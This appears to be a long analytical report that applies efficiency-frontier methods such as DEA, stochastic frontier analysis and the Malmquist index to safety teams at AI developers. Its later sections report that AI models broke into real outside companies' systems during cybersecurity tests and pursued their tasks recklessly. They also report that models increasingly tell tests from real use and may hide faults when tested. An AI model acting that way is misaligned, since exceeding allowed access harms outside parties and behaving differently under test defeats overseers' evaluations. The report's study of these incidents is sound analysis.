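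An even more cautious method, the free disposal hull, compares each developer only with real developers, not with averages of them. No developer in the table used fewer staff than another to fix as many flaws, so all five score 1. An analyst could therefore find waste at four developers, one or none from the same ten numbers, depending on the assumptions.

Statistical tests can help choose between these assumptions. *Nonparametric Models of Production* (Simar and Wilson, 2026) describes tests for constant returns and for convexity, the assumption that averages of real producers are feasible, and cites several studies in which the data did not support convexity. But such tests rely on large samples, and no test could settle the choice with only five developers.

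In a small sample, one developer's data can also greatly change the others' scores. If six of C's 30 flaws turned out to be duplicates, C would have fixed 24, or 0.60 per person, the same as B. Under constant returns, A's score would then rise from 0.67 to 0.83 and D's from 0.60 to 0.75, with no change at either company.

Adding inputs makes a score of 1 easier to get, because any developer with the highest ratio of one output to one input will score 1. Suppose the analyst adds compute, and D uses one unit per flaw fixed while every other developer uses at least two. D's score rises from 0.60 to 1, even under constant returns, because no combination of the others could fix 90 flaws with 90 units of compute.

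Simar and Wilson give a formula for how quickly information runs out. A DEA study of n producers is about as precise as a correctly specified regression on m producers, where:

m ≈ n^(2κ), with κ = 2 ÷ (inputs + outputs + 1) under variable returns

With three inputs and two outputs, κ is 1/3, so the effective sample size is about 100 for 1,000 producers and about three for six producers. The formula applies to large samples, so the figure for six producers is only a rough guide. With 12 or more inputs and outputs in total, Simar and Wilson consider the results meaningless even with hundreds of observations.

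### Putting a range around a DEA score

A's score of 0.67 under constant returns is probably too high, because C, the best producer in the sample, sets the estimated frontier, and a larger sample might include a better one. If the data are accurate, adding producers can lower A's score but can't raise it.

Statisticians often measure uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw many random samples from the original one, repeat the calculation on each and see how much the answer varies. The usual version draws samples of the same size as the original and allows repeats. With five developers, a new sample includes C 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and A's score is then exactly 0.67 again. Simar and Wilson warn against this version for DEA because so many results equal the original estimate that their spread misrepresents its error.

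One of the methods that do work draws smaller samples. The calculation is short enough to do by hand for A under constant returns, using every possible pair of developers:

| Pairs | Best flaws per person | A's score | Excess over 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 pairs with C | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The 3 pairs with B but not C | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| The other 3 pairs | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 |

A sample of two developers therefore overstates A's five-developer score by up to 0.33. The five-developer score should overstate A's true score by less. With one input, one output and constant returns, the error is inversely proportional to the sample size, so the analyst multiplies the excesses from the samples of two by 2/5 and gets 0, 0.07 and 0.13. A's true efficiency would then lie between about 0.53 and 0.67.

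Ten pairs are too few to give a reliable range, but studies with enough producers follow the same steps. The size of the smaller samples matters a great deal. Simar and Wilson describe a way to choose it from the data, and the best choice is often well under half of the full sample. The range covers only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of producers, so miscounted flaws or a missing input can put the true score outside it.

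### Separating luck from inefficiency

DEA in its usual form treats the whole gap below the frontier as inefficiency, even though a team may fix few flaws in a year because the model it tested had few, or because a key engineer was ill. Corrected ordinary least squares, an older regression method, has the same fault. It fits a line through the middle of the data and then raises the line until it touches the best producer, so one lucky producer lowers everyone else's score.

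Two groups of economists proposed SFA in 1977 to deal with luck. The basic equation is:

ln y = f(x) + v − u

Here ln y is the natural logarithm of output, and f(x) is the log of the maximum output possible with inputs x. The noise v can be positive or negative and averages zero. Inefficiency u is zero or more, because poor management can only reduce output. A producer's efficiency is exp(−u), so a producer with u = 0 scores 1 and one with u = 0.36 scores 0.70.

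The analyst observes only the combination ε = v − u, but can separate noise (v) from inefficiency (u) using the shape of the data. Noise spreads producers evenly above and below the frontier, while inefficiency only moves them down, which skews the data downward. The analyst assumes a distribution for each, usually a bell curve for v and half of a bell curve for u, and finds the spreads, σv and σu, that best fit the data.

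This gives the average inefficiency of the whole group. In 1982 James Jondrow and colleagues worked out a best guess for each producer, which is the average u among producers with the same ε:

expected u = (σu σv ÷ σ) × [φ(a) ÷ (1 − Φ(a)) − a]

In this formula, σ = √(σu² + σv²) and a = ε σu ÷ (σ σv). The symbol φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the left of a. With σu at 0.4 and σv at 0.3, the formula gives these results for three producers:

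| Output relative to the frontier | ε | Expected u | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135% | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 74% | −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 55% | −0.6 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

The best performer produced 35 percent more than the frontier level, which is possible only with good luck, so its estimated efficiency is still below 1. The worst performer produced only 55 percent of the frontier level, but its estimated efficiency is 0.66 because the estimator attributes part of the shortfall to bad luck. DEA would have produced a much wider spread of scores.

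Studying 500 more developers would improve the estimates of the frontier and the two spreads, but each developer's inefficiency would remain uncertain because each would still have only one ε, which mixes luck with inefficiency. Sickles and colleagues explain that observing the same producers repeatedly can solve this problem. If yearly luck has a spread of 0.3, its average over nine years has a spread of only 0.1 (0.3 ÷ √9), so a gap that lasts is probably not luck.

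The simplest method of this kind assumes that each producer's inefficiency stays constant over time, which Sickles and colleagues call a strong and often unreasonable assumption. Later models let it change. Basic SFA also assumes that a firm's inefficiency is unrelated to how many inputs it uses. But a developer that knows its safety team is unproductive may hire more people to compensate, so SFA's estimates of both the frontier and the gap could be wrong.

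### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Suppose half of all developers are perfectly efficient and the other half all have a u of 0.6, which is an efficiency of 0.55. A developer with an ε of −0.3 is equally likely to be an efficient one with bad luck or an inefficient one with the same amount of good luck. An analyst who assumed the half bell curve for u would give it the score of 0.76 from the table, but its true efficiency is either 1 or 0.55.

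*Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2019) analyses a similar mistake. If inefficiency takes a few separate values but the researcher assumes a smooth exponential distribution, the estimated efficiencies, the ranking of producers and the apparent effect of outside factors "might be all wrong". The effect of outside factors matters most for Leibenstein's theory, because competition would be one of them.

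Results from real plants vary just as much. *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025) applied several methods to the same data and got average values of u from 1.43 to 2.75. A plant with a u of 1.43 makes 24 percent of what the frontier allows, and one with 2.75 makes 6 percent. The lower estimates came from methods that let inefficiency and noise depend on a plant's inputs. The paper suggests that the other methods may count unrelated differences between plants as inefficiency. A comparison of AI developers could be wrong in the same way if the developers with the largest safety teams also took on the hardest problems.

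The gap is smaller in averages for American banks. Frantz cites a review of 130 studies of financial institutions, in which the average efficiency of American banks was 0.72 with methods such as DEA and 0.84 with methods such as SFA. One likely reason is that DEA counts bad luck as waste.

Researchers have found ways to limit the damage from a bad assumption, but these methods still require assumptions. *Stochastic Frontier Analysis with Generalized Errors* (2020) warns that existing methods can introduce strong, unchecked assumptions, and it compares and averages models instead of relying on one. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (2024) addresses sensitivity to unusual data points, a weakness that SFA's inventors had already noticed.

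*Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) proposes starting with a conclusion, such as "average efficiency is below 0.80", and calculating how far the assumed distributions of inefficiency and noise could both be wrong before the data stopped supporting it. If a small error in either is enough, the conclusion is unreliable. This method would suit a study of AI developers, because nobody has good grounds for choosing one distribution of safety inefficiency over another.

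### Harmful outputs

Farrell's measure has no natural way to account for harm that a producer creates along with its intended output. For example, a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones, and a team could look very efficient by this measure if it blocked almost everything.

Directional distance functions solve this by letting the analyst choose which quantities should rise and which should fall. The analyst looks for the largest β (beta) for which this combination is still feasible:

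inputs x, good output y + β × gy, harmful output b − β × gb

The numbers gy and gb set the direction. Suppose a developer's safeguard stops 50 attacks a day and wrongly blocks 200 harmless requests, and the analyst sets gy to 50 and gb to 200 to match. If best practice with the same staff stops 60 attacks and wrongly blocks 160 requests, β is 0.20, because 50 × 1.2 = 60 and 200 × 0.8 = 160. A β of 0 would mean the developer was already on the frontier.

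The answer depends on the direction, so the analyst has to justify the choice of direction. For example, an analyst who cared only about attacks could set gb to zero and might find little room for improvement in a safeguard that annoys thousands of customers. Simar and Wilson add that each part of the direction must be in the same units as the quantity it changes. Otherwise, the result will depend on whether the analyst counts requests singly or in thousands.

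DEA normally assumes that a producer can discard output without using more inputs or giving up other output. That assumption also needs to change here, because it would mean that a developer could stop wrongly blocking requests without letting more attacks through. Analysts who study pollution usually assume instead that a producer can reduce the harm only by giving up some of the good output or using more inputs.

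### A moving frontier

A score compares producers at one time, so a developer's score can fall even when the developer improves. Suppose developer A raises its rate from 0.50 to 0.60 flaws per person over a year, while C goes from 0.75 to 1.20 because it adopted a new testing method. A's score falls from 0.67 to 0.50, although its staff are getting more done.

The Malmquist index separates the two changes:

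change in productivity = change in efficiency × shift of the frontier

For A, efficiency changed by a factor of 0.50 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75, and the frontier shifted by a factor of 1.20 ÷ 0.75 = 1.60. Multiplying the two gives 1.20, which matches A's 20 percent gain in flaws per person. A became more productive but fell further behind the best available practice. With several inputs and outputs, the frontier may move further for some combinations than for others, so analysts measure the shift at both the producer's old and new positions and average the two.

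This distinction is essential in a fast-moving field because X-inefficiency, Leibenstein's idea, concerns the use of known methods, and it is unclear how soon C's new method should count as known to A. If C kept the method secret, A's lower score would reflect C's secrecy more than A's management.

The index also assumes that the task stays the same. If next year's AI models have half as many flaws, every safety team will fix fewer of them, and the index will show the frontier moving backwards. But safety methods may have improved, and may even be the reason the new models have fewer flaws.

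### Leibenstein turns to DEA

Leibenstein and Maital applied DEA to X-inefficiency in 1992 and also set out to partition it into components. Like Farrell, they looked for savings in inputs. *X-Efficiency of Innovation Processes* (Herimalala and Gaussens, 2012) reports that they suggested a different measure of the gap, a weighted distance they called iota.

Farrell's measure can miss part of the waste when a producer overuses some inputs more than others. Suppose a developer uses 100 engineers and 1,000 units of compute, and the only efficient rival does the same work with 80 engineers and 700 units. Farrell's θ is 0.80, because cutting both inputs by more than a fifth would leave the developer with fewer engineers than the rival. After a cut of one fifth, the developer would still have 800 units of compute, 100 more than the rival, and θ does not count this excess. A distance such as iota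 includes the full gap in both inputs, 20 percent in engineers and 30 percent in compute.

Herimalala and Gaussens extended this approach to outputs and applied it to 80 innovative small and medium-sized firms in Normandy. Their study is one of the closer precedents for safety research, because innovation is also hard to count. They interviewed the owners about what their firms did, and turned the answers into four inputs: capacity for design, organisational learning, knowledge and creativity. The outputs were total factor productivity and an index of how many kinds of innovation each firm had introduced.

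The study found X-inefficiency in 71 percent of the firms. On average, they lost about a third of the innovation they could have achieved. Much of the loss came from congestion, where extra input reduces output. Creative work and organisational learning had the most surplus activity, which the study attributes to poor interaction between the people who explore ideas and the people who put them to use. If safety work suffers from congestion, a developer that hires more staff without improving coordination might get less done.

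The sample was small for a frontier with four inputs and two outputs. Simar and Wilson's formula implies that an estimate from 80 firms is only as precise as a correctly specified regression on about 12. The input data also come from interviews with owners, so an owner who exaggerated how much creative work the firm did would make the firm look less efficient.

A more basic problem is that they called a firm X-inefficient if it was below the frontier for any reason, without measuring anyone's effort or motivation. Button and Weyman-Jones (1994), in *X-Efficiency and Technical Efficiency*, connect the newer frontier methods with Leibenstein's psychological ideas, but acknowledge that an objection like Stigler's is always possible.

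### Poor best practice and unexplained gaps

DEA compares producers with one another, not with what is technically possible. *Operational Research* (2023) notes that efficient producers may form a "best-practice frontier" that differs from the true production frontier. If known methods would have let C's 40 people fix 60 flaws instead of 30, C's true efficiency is 0.50 and A's is 0.33, but DEA under constant returns still gives C a score of 1 and A a score of 0.67.

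Bank branches illustrate this difficulty. *Rationalising Inefficiency* (Asmild, Bogetoft and Hougaard, 2013) re-examined data on 291 branches of a large Canadian bank. An earlier study had found that the average branch could save only 3 to 6 percent of its inputs. Canadian banks compete hard and this one monitored its branches closely, which may have pushed them all close to the true frontier. But the branches also followed similar staffing rules from the same head office. If those rules were wasteful, every branch would waste about the same amount and still get a high efficiency score.

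If AI developers copy one another's tests, their scores could mislead in the same way. An analyst would need a benchmark from outside the group, such as an experiment that shows what a team can achieve with better methods.

For similar reasons, scores from different studies are not directly comparable. The estimates that Frantz lists for Chinese banks range from under 0.50 to 0.97. Some of that range may reflect real differences in efficiency, because the studies covered different banks and years, but each study also built its own frontier. A bank that scores 0.80 against a strong sample may be better run than one that scores 0.95 against a weak sample.

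The gap below the frontier, u, is just as hard to interpret. Sickles and colleagues consider management a key reason why some firms produce more than others, but they note that nobody has modelled the link well enough to calculate management's effect on a particular firm. Analysts therefore treat management as a hidden factor, and the estimated u may also include any other unmeasured factor that lowers output.

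The types of staff a firm has in surplus can suggest why it keeps them. The Canadian bank's branches had few staff to spare overall, but a cheaper mix of staff could have cut their costs by about 17 to 23 percent. The surplus was particularly large among supervisors. Asmild and colleagues point out that supervisors are a useful reserve because they can stand in for almost anyone, and that their position gives them bargaining power, which may protect their jobs. Both explanations fit the data, and the researchers see no obvious way to separate them.

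*Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* proposes a test that counts spending as wasteful only if the firm could have produced the same output and kept the same spare amount of every input for less money. The test counts the rest as potentially useful and measures it as a share of total cost.

Alder, the invented developer with 100 engineers and 1,000 units of compute, shows how generous this test is. Alder spent $150 million on work that would have cost $90 million by the cheapest method, which needed 50 engineers and 800 units. Because Alder has more of both inputs than it needs, an analyst can describe the extra 50 engineers and 200 units as a reserve, and all of its spending passes. A developer that spent the same $150 million on 40 engineers and 2,200 units would fail. It has too few engineers for the cheapest method, so it must be using a more expensive one, and a reserve can't explain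 that extra cost. The test can therefore detect an odd mix of inputs, but it detects none of Alder's waste, which is indistinguishable from a reserve like Elm's.

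## What is known about safety inputs and outputs at AI developers

Scoring developers' safety teams requires knowing how many people and how much compute each team uses, and what it achieves with them. Outsiders have fairly good figures for the leading developers' total spending, but almost none for the part that goes to safety. Most measures of safety output describe a developer's policies or publications rather than any reduction in risk.

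### Spending and compute

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a database of 11 AI companies with 51 staff counts and 14 figures for spending on compute. An entry can show whether the compute was used for research or for serving customers, but the database has no field for safety. None of Epoch AI's other listed datasets, on subjects from chip sales to public opinion, covers safety spending or staffing.

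Epoch AI has also broken down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
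| Other costs | Included above | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' IPO documents. Anthropic's are less certain because Epoch AI worked them out from press reports of the company's projections.

Safety spending could be in any of these rows. Testing a model before release uses research compute, monitoring it afterwards may use the same chips that serve customers, and both need staff. The table would be the same whether Anthropic devoted 2 percent of its 2025 expenses to safety ($194 million) or 20 percent ($1.94 billion).

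In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that less than 10 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its released models. The rest paid for experiments, generated training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. It presumably included safety research, but outsiders can't tell how much.

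Spending also overstates how much computing a research team gets done. Denain and Wu point out that research chips sit idle between runs and lose time to failed jobs and debugging. Suppose two safety teams each rent 1,000 chips, and one gets 30 percent of their theoretical output while the other gets 20 percent. The second team does a third less computing for the same money. The gap might come from poor management or from experiments that need frequent pauses. Records of how each team uses its chips would be some of the best evidence on unused capacity, but developers do not seem to publish them.

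Even a developer's total compute is uncertain when its parent company has many other businesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts Google DeepMind's compute in late 2025 at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses.

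Anthropic's prospectus states on its cover that the company's public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, but accounting rules do not require it to report safety spending separately. American companies usually report expenses by function, such as research, sales and administration. The ten main points that Mowshowitz draws from the prospectus include cash, cash flow and computing commitments but no safety budget. This is only weak evidence that the prospectus has none, because a summary can leave things out. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even if Anthropic published a safety budget, the figure would depend heavily on how managers classified the company's shared pool of chips.

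A developer can't spend more on safety than it spends in total, so these figures could show underinvestment like Birch's only where the whole budget was too small for adequate safety work. They can't show unused staff, misdirected work or a reserve.

### Staff, job adverts and AI agents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, included a survey that asked roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but did not give headcounts.

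Figures for total staff are easier to find but hard to compare. According to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, OpenAI's count includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Companies also differ in how much work they give to contractors.

Researchers have studied AI developers' job adverts because they are public. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that in March 2026 research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent respectively. They did not separate safety from other research. They caution that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet.

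Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of both companies' job adverts, which someone could search for safety roles. Job titles may make these fairly easy to find, since Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic names the exact harm when it recruits specialists in severe risks. A rise in safety adverts might mean that a developer was correcting underinvestment, or that its safety staff were leaving.

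The specialists earn in the mid to upper $200,000s. A hundred of them at $275,000 each would cost $27.5 million a year in salary. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about six hours at its third-quarter rate. An analyst who counted only people could therefore miss the most expensive input.

Headcount also leaves out work by AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The figure covers interactive agents across the whole company, not safety teams in particular, but it shows that counting only people could miss much of the work.

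Suppose two safety teams each have 100 people. One has no agents and fixes 50 flaws, while the other uses agents at Anthropic's rate and fixes 80. Judged by headcount, with constant returns to scale, the team without agents scores 0.63 (50 ÷ 80) and the other scores 1. The comparison changes once the analyst counts the agents' work:

| Value of an agent's hour | Labour of the team with agents | Its flaws per unit of labour | Score without agents | Score with agents |
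|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1 |
| A tenth of a person's hour | 160 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of a person's hour | 400 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for safety work, and the answer probably changes with each new model.

Agents could also create a new kind of unused capacity. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so human attention now limits how much agents can contribute. If a safety team's agents flag 1,000 possible flaws a week and its staff can examine 200, the developer pays for 800 warnings that nobody reads. Applying the finding to safety teams is an inference, because the study did not measure safety work separately.

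### Safety's share of published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) uses publications to estimate how developers divide their research. It covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind has listed since 2023. One of Google's AI models estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

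Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, seemed to rise slightly at DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. The fall could mean that Anthropic was moving in Birch's direction, but the author suggests that its product teams may simply have started to publish more. Suppose a developer completes 30 safety projects and 70 capability projects every year. If it publishes 20 of the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects, safety's share of its publications is 67 percent. If it publishes 20 of each the next year, the share falls to 50 percent, even though safety still makes up 30 percent of its completed projects.

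Readers of a *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* cross-post pointed out several other biases:

- Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog that the count missed, which makes its share look too low.
- Developers rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models, which makes safety's share look too high at all of them.
- DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main AI models, which makes its share look low compared with the others.

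The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so one more safety post could change a year's share by around 17 percentage points. The margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap. The author accepts much of this, calling the count accurate but doubting its connection to the quantity of interest.

A better count of papers might reveal underinvestment, and sorting them by topic might reveal neglected risks, as at Cedar, but no count of papers could distinguish Alder from Elm.

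### Grades for policies and disclosure

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index has 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded nine AI developers on evidence available up to 3 June 2026, and the institute converted the grades to numbers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. None of the other six scored above 1.32.

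Most of the indicators concern what a developer does, promises or discloses, such as whether it runs certain tests, has a whistleblower policy or publishes its instructions to its models. One indicator is whether the developer completed the institute's survey. Promises and disclosures may not reflect practice, because a developer can ignore a policy it has published or do careful work without disclosing it. The institute finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it could not assess how much developers invest in protecting their models from theft because they rarely disclose this.

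The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so the information-sharing score counts as much as the harm score. If DeepMind raised its information-sharing score by 1.7 points, to about the maximum, its overall score would rise by 0.28 (1.7 ÷ 6). Its overall score would then match OpenAI's without any model becoming safer.

Counting tests and research projects as output would also distort an efficiency score, because they are ways of using safety inputs. A developer that ran twice as many tests for the same protection would look twice as productive.

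The Current Harms domain comes closest to measuring output. Its nine indicators include results on standard safety tests and each company's record of serious incidents. The institute treats the test results as a minimum and says the domain probably understates real harm, because effects such as psychological damage are hard to measure and to trace to a company. A company's incident record depends on how many people use its products as well as on how safe those products are.

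In July 2026, a month after the institute's evidence cutoff, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Two of the institute's reviewers had singled out OpenAI's assessments for covering the broadest range of risks. The incident shows that thorough testing is not always safe. This one incident doesn't prove the reviewers wrong, since a developer that tests more has more chances for a test to go badly.

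The index is more useful for finding neglected work. It found that no developer had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models it examined. Such a trial is a controlled experiment on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. The lack of trials could mean that developers work on the wrong tasks, as Cedar does. It could also mean that they spend too little, as Birch does, because these trials need extra money and participants. The lack of trials is weaker evidence of unused capacity like Alder's.

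Some survey answers are relevant to the kind of reserve Elm has. Z.ai reported holding a full emergency drill within the past year. OpenAI described on-call staff and a system for withdrawing a faulty model, which it had used when an update made one of its models too flattering. These answers describe procedures, and neither company said how many people it could spare in an emergency.

Outsiders may also be getting less information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2023, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies. For example, if ten companies kept a score of 58 and four newcomers scored 13, the average would fall to 45 even though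 no company had reduced its disclosure. Less disclosure makes all four shortfalls harder to detect, but it is not evidence of any of them.

### A safety team without enough chips

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team and pledged 20 percent of its compute to the team's work. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

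Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to their claims, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team until he resigned that month, said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the pledge covered four years and, according to one source, nobody had specified how to calculate it. It could have meant 5 percent a year, in which case the team was due only about 4 percent after ten months. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. The refused requests are better evidence that the team was short of compute than the fact that it did not receive 20 percent.

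Such a shortage can leave a team with surplus researchers that some efficiency scores miss. Suppose, for simplicity, that each researcher needs ten units of compute to work productively, and a team has 25 researchers but only 150 units. The compute supports only 15 of them, so the other ten add nothing. The team would still score 1 on Farrell's measure, because no rival could do the same work with less compute. A measure such as Leibenstein and Maital's iota, which counts the excess in each input, would include the ten surplus researchers. The real team was less constrained than this. It published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, though a source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

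If Kahn's account is right, OpenAI was paying skilled people whose work it did not fully use. That fits the definition of unused safety capacity, but there is no sign of low effort in the account. The immediate cause was underinvestment in a second input, so the team had both Alder's problem and Birch's.

Whether this was X-inefficiency depends on why OpenAI's leaders refused the team compute. If they hired researchers and then, through bad planning, failed to equip them, it was poor management. If they decided that the chips would earn more elsewhere, the underused researchers were a side effect of pursuing another aim, as Stigler would have argued. They may also have thought the team's proposals were unlikely to work, in which case refusing could have been sensible. Some of Kahn's sources blamed internal politics and said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it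 compute. Their account suggests poor management, but it comes from people familiar with the team's side of the dispute.

Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If pressure to launch products was the reason, competition created unused safety capacity here instead of removing it. The case gives little reason to suspect Cedar's problem, because nobody showed that the team worked on the wrong questions. The unused capacity also does not look like Elm's reserve, because researchers without chips would be of limited help in an emergency.

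### Tests that could reach the internet

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. This may be an example of a developer not taking an easy precaution. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

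Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Checking that a computer meant to be isolated can't reach the internet is an old and simple security practice. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests a year on such computers, and an engineer takes 15 minutes to check the isolation for each test. The checks would take 250 hours, or an eighth of a working year, and cost $125,000 if an engineer costs $1 million a year. If one test in 250 had a faulty connection, the checks could prevent four incidents a year for about $31,000 each.

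A shortage of money or staff is therefore an unlikely explanation, which counts against a diagnosis like Birch's. Unused capacity is more plausible, because the staff and the method were probably available. Misdirected effort is plausible too, since a team that concentrates on what a model can do may neglect what surrounds it. The incidents provide no evidence about a reserve.

The case for unused capacity would be strong if staff had skipped the check, but much weaker if they had run it and it had missed the connection. The number of tests also matters, because four failures in 400 tests would suggest a careless routine, while four in 400,000 would suggest a good one with rare lapses. If the four failures came from testers reusing a single faulty setup, they would count as one lapse.

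The missing precaution looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. A developer might have 40 equally cheap checks to choose from, and running all of them would cost $5 million a year. Before the incidents, its managers may not have known which one they would need.

If several developers made the same mistake, they may share a bad habit, which DEA would miss. If a developer fixed its test setup and then let the same fault return a year later, ignorance could not explain the lapse. That developer would resemble the managers in India and Pakistan who went back to their old methods.

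### How far the data are from a score

An efficiency score requires data on a team's inputs and output over the same period. Neither Epoch AI nor the Future of Life Institute has such data for any developer's safety work. The only safety headcount in the institute's survey is Z.ai's "10+", with no count of what those people achieved.

Disclosing the share of compute used for safety would not be enough to measure a developer's efficiency, because its total compute is also uncertain. If Google DeepMind announced that exactly 5 percent of its compute went to safety in late 2025, Epoch AI's range for the total would put that share anywhere from 50,000 to 125,000 H100-equivalents. If the best-run team elsewhere could do the same work with 60,000, DeepMind's efficiency score would be 0.48 at the top of the range (60,000 ÷ 125,000) and 1 at the bottom, where DeepMind would use less than that team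 and so set the frontier itself. Counting staff and AI agents and choosing a measure of output would add further uncertainty.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a typical safety team wastes 5 percent of its resources or 50 percent. Developers could fill many of the gaps on inputs by recording how staff spend their time, which teams use which chips and which checks get done. But they may know little more than outsiders about how much this work reduces the risk of a rare disaster.

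## How a study of unused safety capacity could work

With better records, researchers could track how safety work changes when competitive pressure rises. The four views of unused capacity lead to different expectations about that change. This table assumes that a rival releases a better model and that the pressure reaches the managers of safety teams.

| View | Safety inputs | Idle capacity | Output per input | Response to incidents |
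|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pressure leaves capacity unused | Same or lower | Falls | Rises | Same or faster |
| Apparent waste serves other aims | Depends on the aims | Falls, but staff want something in return | Same for declared aims, unclear for risk reduction | No clear change |
| Slack is a reserve | Same or lower | Falls | Rises in routine work | Slower |
| Competition changes investment | Lower in a race, higher if customers reward safety | None before or after | Little change, or a rise if the team drops its least useful work | Slower with fewer inputs, faster with more |

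Most of these entries are inferences, because only the investment models were about AI.

A cut in safety spending is consistent with all four views, so observing a cut doesn't help distinguish between them. Higher output per person after a cut is not much better evidence, because it can occur even if the team had no slack. Suppose the maximum number of flaws a team can fix is 10 times the square root of its headcount, because it fixes the easy ones first. An efficient team of 100 people fixes 100 flaws, and after a cut to 64 people it fixes 80. The number of flaws fixed per person rises from 1 to 1.25.

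Total output is more informative. A wasteful team of 100 that fixed only 70 flaws could still fix 70 after the same cut. If inputs fall and total output holds steady, the developer has probably removed slack. Unannounced drills before and after the cut would help show whether that slack was waste or a reserve.

Leibenstein's view is harder to distinguish from Stigler's, because both allow output per person to rise. Data on pay, working hours and resignations can be of some help in telling them apart. If an easy pace was part of the engineers' compensation, those who lose it should ask for more money or start to leave. If output rises and neither happens, poor management better explains the earlier shortfall.

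### Following teams inside developers

A researcher could track individual safety teams every quarter, recording the hours that people and AI agents work, the compute they use and the tasks they finish. To make the tasks comparable, outside experts could plant flaws in the systems each team checks. The researcher would then know how many planted flaws there were to find, whereas the total number of naturally occurring flaws is unknown.

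The most useful comparison is between teams at the same developer. One team might prevent data leaks, which customers notice, while another works to prevent rare disasters. Both have the same senior managers and similar pay. After a rival gains ground, the leak team might go from finding 20 planted flaws per 1,000 hours to finding 26, while the disaster team goes from 20 to 22. The leak team's rate would then have risen by 4 more flaws than the disaster team's, or 20 percent of the starting rate. The rise of 2 that both teams share could come from better tools.

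The main threat is that managers move people between teams. If the best engineers leave the disaster team for the leak team, the gap widens without anyone becoming more efficient. The researcher would therefore need to follow individuals as well as teams.

Planted flaws also work better in ordinary software than in a model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model with a planted bad habit might therefore hide it during the test, which would give a competent team a poor score.

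### Giving several developers the same task

Researchers could also give every developer the same task and resources. For example, each could receive a system with 50 planted flaws, five engineers, 1,000 units of compute and 20 working days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests that at least 20 working days is suitable for most model evaluations.

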